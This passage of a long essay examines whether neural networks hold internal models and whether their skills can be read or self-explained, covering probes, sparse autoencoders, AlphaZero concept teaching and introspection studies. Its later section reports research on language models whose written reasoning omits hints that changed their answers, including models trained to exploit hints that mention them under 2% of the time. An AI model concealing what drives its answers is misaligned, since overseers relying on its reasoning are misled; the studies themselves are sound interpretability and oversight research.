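In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no internal model. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and did the same for the agent's own movements. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often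 grew from both ends at once, and the agent appeared to replace some that were blocked.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and pointed the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the levels that tested its own path, and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the levels that tested a box's path. Random changes of the same size worked in at most 34%. The difference is large, although the levels were specially designed and the 200 of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25.

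The plan also improved while the agent did nothing. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of a level, the probes predicted what it would later do more accurately. During training, the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time around when its plans became readable. This partly meets Ramsey's demand for a structure that a system can use offline to solve a problem about something else.

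Richens's theorem on general agents could show only that a capable agent's choices encode a model. Researchers found that the Sokoban agent contained predictions of its actions' effects, and they changed its behaviour by changing those predictions. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a second type of network and a second game. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

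### Sums and orbits

In these games, the network's success seems to depend partly on something like the real structure of the task. Other networks succeed without it.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how language models do short sums without written working. They traced most of the models' accuracy to a small share of their neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and promotes answers that fit it. For 47 + 38, some neurons might promote answers between 80 and 90, and others answers that end in 5. No single neuron finds the answer, but both groups promote 85. The models did not add column by column and carry a one, as a schoolchild would. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the models did worse mainly on sums to which that pattern applied.

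The paper's title calls this a "bag of heuristics". The models lack a general procedure for addition, and in this they resemble Dreyfus's picture of an expert who distinguishes a great many special cases and has a response to each. But their skill still involves representation, because a neuron that responds to answers between 80 and 90 carries information about the sum, affects the output and can be wrong.

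Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for a general law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

*F = Gm₁m₂ / r²*

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the star and the planet, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also covers falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

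To find out which the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used an inductive bias probe. They gave the network a little data on a new task and looked at how it generalised. If it had computed orbits from forces, a few examples should have been enough to teach it to predict the force on a planet, but it learned this badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched its predictions, they got a meaningless expression rather than Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

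This is possible because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces involved. A few recent positions are enough to tell which curve a planet is on and how fast it is moving, and a network that continues the curve will predict the orbit correctly. The result shows that near-perfect prediction is poor evidence of a deep internal model. The network still needed some record of the curve, so the result doesn't show that it represented nothing. It may also have contained information about forces that the brief extra training failed to bring out.

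Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. Networks trained on the game tended to generalise according to which moves were legal rather than according to the whole board, so they were liable to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the success of Nanda's probes, because a network can have an accurate record of the board but use it for only one purpose. Probes and edits show that a network has such a record and uses it to predict moves. The inductive bias probe shows that when the network learns something new, it relies mostly on the distinctions that mattered for its old task.

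### Fractured and entangled representations

A network that gives all the right answers may still be badly organised inside. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, the network stores a single piece of information as several unconnected pieces. It might work out the left and right sides of a symmetrical face separately. In an entangled representation, features that should be independent affect each other, so changing the mouth might also distort the eyes.

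Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures but differed internally. In the bred network for a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

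These networks are tiny, and each had to learn only one picture, so training put little pressure on them to develop reusable structure. Training on millions of different examples creates much more of that pressure. Nanda and colleagues could change one tile in Othello-GPT's internal board and leave the others as they were, which is evidence that ordinary training doesn't always produce a muddle. But the hypothesis may well be right about parts of large networks. The neurons for sums, for instance, look fractured because many of them implement separate tricks for what one procedure could do.

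### Tacit knowledge in language models

Evans and Davies's test, which they illustrated with a language of a hundred sentences, asks whether one state explains a whole group of abilities. If it does, the abilities should be lost together and change together. Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense. Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can meet his three conditions:

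- *Semantic description*: what goes into and comes out of the process has a meaning, so that one can describe the process as, say, going from a name to a fact about its bearer.
- *Causal systematicity*: where the descriptions follow a common pattern, a common mechanism produces it.
- *Syntactic structure*: the states that the mechanism responds to have some physical feature in common, which is why it treats them alike.

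In Othello, a disc on one tile can decide whether several different moves are legal. A single edit to Othello-GPT's record of a tile made nearly all of its predictions fit the new board. If the network had learned each move separately, the edit should have affected some of these moves and left others alone. The state for a tile therefore plays the same role as the state for a name in Evans's speaker, and the direction that stands for "mine" is a physical feature that a mechanism can respond to.

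It is less clear whether the network has a single state for the rule of capture, which would correspond to the rule that combines names and predicates. The network seems to use shortcuts late in a game, which suggests that it applies several partial rules instead. So a network can meet the test for particular facts but not for the general rule that connects them.

Experiments on language models have given similarly mixed results. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered some weights in a GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answered differently worded questions as if the tower were in Rome, as one would expect if the change had affected a common cause of those answers. In 2023, however, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but was much worse at naming her son when given her name. If a single state represented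 the fact, it should have served for both questions. This result is not decisive, since people who know the alphabet perfectly also struggle to recite it backwards.

If Kumar and colleagues are right, the test will often not give a clear yes or no. With a fractured representation, damage to one piece would take away some of the sentences about John and leave the rest. With an entangled one, it would also harm sentences about other people. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much of a group of abilities changes together, and how much else changes with it.

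### What is left of Dreyfus's and Brooks's claims

Dreyfus was right that a system can become skilled without being given rules, and without keeping a separate record of each case it has learned from. Nobody gave Othello-GPT the rules of Othello, and nobody has found anything like a written rule inside it. The models that add numbers without writing out the steps seem to have no general rule for addition. For these skills, the symbolic approach of MYCIN's builders was unnecessary, as Dreyfus had said.

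Dreyfus was wrong to think that this also made representations unnecessary. Othello-GPT had no stored rules but did have a record of the board, and the Sokoban agent had plans. These networks also provide the kind of evidence that Webber's objection needed. Othello-GPT's code for "mine" and "yours" specifies a state of affairs and can be false, yet the network can't put it into words. Dreyfus could correctly answer that the experiments concern networks rather than brains, and that they don't show what it is like to play tennis. But he offered networks to explain how skill is possible without representations, and they no longer support that explanation.

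Brooks's hypothesis that representation is the wrong unit for building intelligent systems has held up better as engineering advice than as a description of the resulting systems. These networks learned their tasks without their designers building in symbols or maps, but some of them formed internal models. The evidence is mixed on Brooks's rejection of a central model that the whole system uses. Othello-GPT's record of the board is fairly central because every later layer can use it, though it is nothing like Shakey's list of entries.

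Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model holds up well. The agents that showed clear signs of a map were the blind ones, and even they tended to forget detours that had not helped them reach the goal. By 1991 Brooks had accepted partial models suited to a particular task, and most of what researchers have found fits that description.

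## Whether outsiders can read a skill that its owner cannot state

The researchers who found boards and plans inside networks mostly knew what they were looking for. A skill is harder to read when nobody knows which concepts it involves. Subbarao Kambhampati, in his 2021 Communications of the ACM column "Polanyi's Revenge", doubts that people will manage to read such a skill in a system that has learned everything from examples.

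### Kambhampati's argument

Kambhampati accepts that machines have to learn from examples when people have no explicit knowledge to offer, as with recognising faces. He objects to making them learn what people could have told them. For instance, researchers had a system learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He compares this to a new employee who refuses advice about the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

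He thinks this habit makes AI systems hard to understand as well as inefficient. His argument has three steps:

1. Systems that learn from raw data form their own representations.
2. Those representations need not match the concepts people reason with.
3. There is therefore little reason to expect people to be able to interpret the systems' reasoning in any meaningful way.

The first step fits AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. It fits language models less well, because they learn from text in which people have already stated much of what they know.

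The second step is true, but representations can match human concepts without anyone designing them to, as McGrath and colleagues found with AlphaZero. This is not very surprising, since a passed pawn is valuable whoever is playing, and two learners may notice it independently.

The third step doesn't follow even where the representations do differ, because people can sometimes work out an unfamiliar method. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. We do this sort of sum with hours: nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using 113 in place of 12. They found that it turned each number into an angle on a circle.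 On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network combined its angles with a rule from trigonometry:

*cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B*

The network did this on several circles, with the numbers spaced differently around each, and gave the answer that matched on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's activity. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the parts that carried the angles, but not when they removed the rest. Nobody had designed this method and the network could not describe it, but outsiders could write it down.

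Other people may still be able to read a skill that its owner cannot state. Even Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of what a skilled person does, and people who study a network have much more to work with than a film. They can record every activation, rerun the same moment a thousand times, and change one number to see what happens, none of which is possible with a fire commander. But as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, we already have the exact calculation that a network performs, and hardly anyone thinks this is enough to understand it.

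Kambhampati wants developers to give machines explicit knowledge wherever people have it. This would probably help a doctor and a diagnostic system discuss a case in the same terms. But it can't help with tasks for which people have only tacit knowledge, where a network's method is most likely to be unfamiliar. He also grants that systems that learn only from data might eventually share concepts with us and explain themselves, though he thinks they are far from doing so.

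### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a good test of how much of a skill outsiders can extract, because it plays chess better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

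They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. An ordinary probe would not have found new ones, since somebody has to label the examples it learns from. They used AlphaZero's own preferences instead:

1. They collected positions from its games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Whatever separated the two versions was likely to be advanced.
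2. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and some that it rated lower. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score at every step:

   *v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻*

Here *z⁺* stands for the activations at one step of the preferred continuation, *z⁻* for those at the same step of a worse one, and the dot for a weighted sum like a linear probe's. They reversed the sign for plans that avoid something. They also kept the weights as small as possible overall, which makes most of them zero and so leaves out irrelevant information.
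3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions, trained it on some positions that fitted the concept, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether each remaining concept was new by trying to rebuild its weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

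Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would pass both filters. Passing the last filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of the human games in the sample, but a human may still have had the idea before.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's:

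| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is encouraging, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which measures how much the average could vary by chance. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and with that spread the standard error can't be below about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three times its standard error, and most of it comes from a few puzzles.

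The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions or only took both tests. The players may have learned to look for the kind of odd move AlphaZero tends to play, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are less likely to be affected. They did run such a comparison on the pupil network, which learned faster from a concept's own positions than from random ones. But training on the concept's positions also made the network better at random positions, so even the network learned something more general than the concept.

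One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to move his bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked from g5 and retreated to e3 after Black drove the bishop away with a pawn. The pawn move weakens Black's king, but White benefits only several moves later, when it can profitably sacrifice the queen. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept and two of the later four.

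Schut and colleagues can describe each of these plans, but they admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Their method produces no written description of a concept. The grandmasters learned from examples, as Polanyi's medical student did at the bedside. If they did acquire AlphaZero's concepts, the knowledge stayed tacit as it passed from one expert to another. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn from a network than that they can put its concepts into words.

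### Concepts without words

Hewitt and colleagues think this will be a common problem, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Even a network's measure of how positive a film review is may differ from ours in ways we miss because we use the same word for both. They also reject the idea that larger models will come to share all our concepts. A system that outperforms people probably uses knowledge we don't have, so the gap may widen as systems improve.

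They suggest inventing words. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. They add a new word, put it in requests such as "give me a ___ answer", and adjust only that word's numbers until the model gives the desired kind of answer. In one test, they asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a number chosen at random. A new word trained to mean roughly "different from before" made its guesses much more varied.

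A follow-up shows how far a model's use of a word can differ from ours. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to produce one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack". This makes little sense to an English speaker, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, also became much briefer. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

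The same experiments also suggest that ordinary language can often replace the new words if the description is long enough. Across seven simple concepts, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the target. When Gemma's own longer descriptions replaced those words in the request, the figure was 83%, and with the best single synonyms it was 39%. But these were concepts that people already have names for, such as flattery and brevity, so a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop move would be a harder test.

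Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have a description in existing words, but say the description could be too long to be useful, as if we had to define "house" every time we mentioned one. They also accept that people can have a word for something without understanding it. A new word lets people ask for a concept and use it in different sentences, and they may then learn what it means much as children learn words.

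### Descriptions that leave things out

Researchers who don't know which concepts to look for need a way to break a network into parts. Single neurons are a poor choice, because many of them respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. The most popular alternative has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

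*a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Here *a* is the full set of activations, each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *a* accurately while keeping nearly all the *f*'s at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and try to name it. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the feature's strength, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation, so the feature evidently affected what the model wrote.

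A list of features can contain many good ones and still miss much of what the network does. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Nobody can identify what the features leave out, though it evidently matters for predicting text.

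Features have also done badly in practical tests. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), a team at Google DeepMind tried to detect requests with a harmful purpose. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't been trained on, while probes limited to a few features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team decided to give this research lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for features.

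*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a possible reason. Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data they had built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. A description can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well and still divide it into the wrong parts.

These results count against sparse autoencoders, not against reading networks in general. The linear probe in DeepMind's test detected harmful purpose very well, but somebody had to know to look for it. That knowledge is missing when nobody can describe the skill. Sparse autoencoders may still help by suggesting ideas for researchers to test in other ways.

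### Explanations too long to follow

Filling the gaps in a description makes it longer. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 16 million features for GPT-4 would need about 22 years of full-time work to read them all, and would still not know how the features interact.

Researchers can instead explain one answer at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affected each other while Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, a step it didn't write down, and then produced "Austin". The researchers tested this short explanation by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

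Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that even then the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A model may write thousands of words in a single task. Other models can help read the results, but then people have to trust those models' summaries.

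Some researchers hope for a complete map of every part of a network and its function. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, and still can't explain its behaviour from the map. The comparison is not exact, because a wiring diagram leaves out how strongly the neurons affect each other, which we do know for artificial networks. But it suggests that people may learn little about a whole network from a full inventory of its parts.

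### Judging an explanation by its use

If an explanation can't be both complete and short, we need a way to decide what it may leave out. Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders, worked on this problem with the psychologists Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller in a US defence research programme on explainable AI. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Jordan Litman, distinguishes four questions that people tend to confuse: whether an explanation looks good to experts, whether users find it satisfying, whether users understand the system accurately, and whether they work better with the system.

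One of their tests is to show users new cases and ask what the system will do. If users predict better after an explanation than before it, they have learned something from it. This is more demanding than asking whether they feel they understand, since people readily overestimate how well they understand even a zip or a lock. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found a similar gap in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), where users' ratings of explanations did not indicate which ones helped them predict what a model would do.

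The prediction test makes the three obstacles easier to handle. An explanation can consist of examples if there are no words for the concept. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect the user's predictions, and it has to be short enough to use. By this standard, the AlphaZero study partly succeeded, because the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves.

Anyone who could always predict AlphaZero's next move could play as well as AlphaZero. So for a system that is better than its users, we can reasonably ask only for coarser predictions, such as what it is aiming at or when it is likely to go wrong. Sharkey and colleagues set a higher standard for researchers. They define understanding as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

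People who can predict a system's answers may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and some people saw how it worked while others saw only its answers. People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its answers. But people who could see a formula's workings were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at. An explanation therefore needs testing on cases where the system fails as well as on typical ones.

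### Trust without an explanation

People often rely on experts they can't understand. A hospital may trust a nurse's sense that a baby is ill because she has usually been right, and it can treat a machine the same way. A long record can even be fairly precise. If a system has handled *n* independent cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly:

*3 / n*

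After 1,000 cases without a failure, that is 0.3%. No interpretability method currently offers such a clear guarantee.

The guarantee applies only if future cases resemble past ones, much as Kahneman and Klein trusted intuition only in a regular environment. Kambhampati mentions a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, which Julia Winkler and colleagues tested in 2019. It cleared 84% of the harmless moles in ordinary photographs, but only 46% of the same moles when the skin beside them had ink marks. Doctors tend to mark moles that worry them, so the network had probably learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. A clinic that photographed moles before marking them could not have discovered this from the network's record.

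Irrelevant cues can mislead people too, but we have a rough idea of which changes affect their judgment. No dermatologist would mistake ink for a symptom. We may not know which changes to worry about when a network has formed its own concepts, so reading its internal activity could add to what we learn from its track record. If researchers had found that the melanoma system relied on ink, they could have predicted the failure before it affected any patient.

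Deliberate attacks can reveal such weaknesses too. The Go program KataGo plays better than any human, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until too late. The trick is simple enough for people to learn. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

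## Whether a skilled system can explain itself

Asking a system how it did something would be much quicker than examining its network from outside. People usually have an answer when asked how they did something, but a sincere answer can still be wrong about what happened in the person's head.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. When asked for their reasons, people cited qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

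Much of the paper reviews other people's experiments. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up at a slide that announced an electric shock but stayed steady when a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without taking them for heartbeats. But when they were asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no drop in fear. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree more with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

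Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by applying theories about what usually causes what. This would explain why people can easily say why they liked a film or took a job, but not how they recalled their mother's maiden name. They have plenty of everyday theories about preferences and choices, but none about how memory works. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson asked observers who had only heard about an experiment what would have influenced the participants, and the observers gave much the same reasons as the participants did.

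*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that this comparison confounds the test. It also called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. These objections are reasonable. A participant and an observer can give the same reason even if the participant remembers it and the observer guesses, and a shopper who has just named the best stockings may feel obliged to find something good about them.

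The main criticism of the stocking experiment, made in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that it tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe the decision as they make it. A shopper may have correctly noticed that the last pair seemed softest to her, and missed only that its position made it seem so. This is a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with explaining a skill, because there we want to know the causes.

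A later experiment also suggests that people sometimes misreport even the decision itself. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph instead, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none.

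The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued, however, that people can accurately report thoughts they hold in mind one after another, especially if they say them aloud at the time. Reports of what someone noticed are therefore more reliable than reports of why she acted, so Klein's interviewers had good reason to ask nurses and fire commanders mostly about what they had noticed.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

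In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues also found a close parallel in a machine. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 when it has to answer at once, without written working. The model uses two paths at the same time:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. It treats the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and produces a signal for a sum near 92.
2. The other path uses only the last digits. One feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.
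3. The two signals combine. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, so the model answers 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched to the method it described.

The feature for 6 and 9 also works when nobody has asked for a sum. In one text, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature helped it reach 1995 by, in effect, adding 36 to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, although its explanation included nothing like it.

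Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations in which people add the ones, carry and add the tens, and training rewarded the model for predicting those words. Training also rewarded it for predicting correct answers, whatever method its weights used to produce them. Training never compared the explanation with the activations that had produced the answer. The model also could not have copied a description of its own method from a textbook, since textbooks describe how people add.

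If this is right, a model that did carry the 1 would give the same explanation. The explanation would then be true, but it still wouldn't be evidence of how the model added. Nisbett and Wilson said much the same about people who explain themselves correctly by luck.

The model's explanation describes a sound method, and a child could learn to add from it. The model has explicit knowledge of that method and tacit knowledge of another, rather like the flight instructors who taught a rule for scanning their instruments but didn't follow it. This evidence comes from one small model doing one kind of sum, so it doesn't show that all of a model's explanations differ from the methods it uses.

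### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

If the model had worked through the columns in writing before it answered, it would have had the carried 1 written down to use. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. This may not fully solve the problem. The text comes before the answer and can affect it, but it may leave out other things that also affected the answer.

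*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C or a file that appears to contain the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

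In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the type of training predicted it better than model size did. Models mentioned a hint 35.5% of the time when it appealed to consistency and 53.9% when it was presented as someone's opinion.

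These figures are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases and found overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of an opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. But the written reasoning is an incomplete record however the mentions are counted.

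Young also searched for keywords and found signs that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That is possible, but a final answer is usually a short summary that omits a lot, so the gap alone doesn't show suppression. It does show that a user who sees only the final answer learns much less about what led to it.

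In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One explanation is that a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, so the model has to address it in writing. A helpful hint agrees with the answer, so the model can reach that answer without discussing the hint. If so, written reasoning is least informative when a hidden influence agrees with the rest of the reasoning.

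Models also write misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

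Written reasoning can be useful without being complete. A model may need to write down the steps of a long calculation to finish it, but it can usually answer a multiple-choice question without them. Because the hint experiments use multiple-choice questions, they test written reasoning where a model depends on it least.

### Evidence of self-knowledge

To show that a system has access to its own workings, its explanation should be correct and should depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different explanation. Without that dependence, a correct explanation might be a lucky guess. Researchers can test for it by changing a network and then asking the network about the change.

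In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of choices between a safe option and a gamble, in which the right answer was always the gamble. The examples never mentioned a liking for risk. When asked to describe itself, the model used words such as "bold", and it rated its willingness to take risks higher than a version trained on cautious choices rated its own. They also trained a model to write code with security flaws without telling it about the flaws, and it said that its code was insecure.

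These models described themselves correctly, and their descriptions depended on their training. But they described what they tend to do rather than how they do it, just as a cyclist who can't say how she balances can still say that she rides fast. A tendency to choose risky options might also lead a model to pick "bold" as a description without inspecting itself, because the word often appears with such options in ordinary text.

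In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether language models can report a passing internal state. He recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as bread, and added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought, and he asked whether it noticed one. The model succeeded if it said yes and then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought.

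A detection rate of twenty per cent is far too low to rely on, but the model can't have been guessing, because it raised no false alarms. It also reported the thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

Lindsey also started a model's reply with a word unrelated to the conversation, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it might invent a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier state, but the reason was made up, much like the man's remark about earrings.

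### What makes part of a network reportable

These results raise the question of why a model can report some of its internal states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model is able to put into words. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which gives every word a score (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is:

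*word scores = W · J · a*

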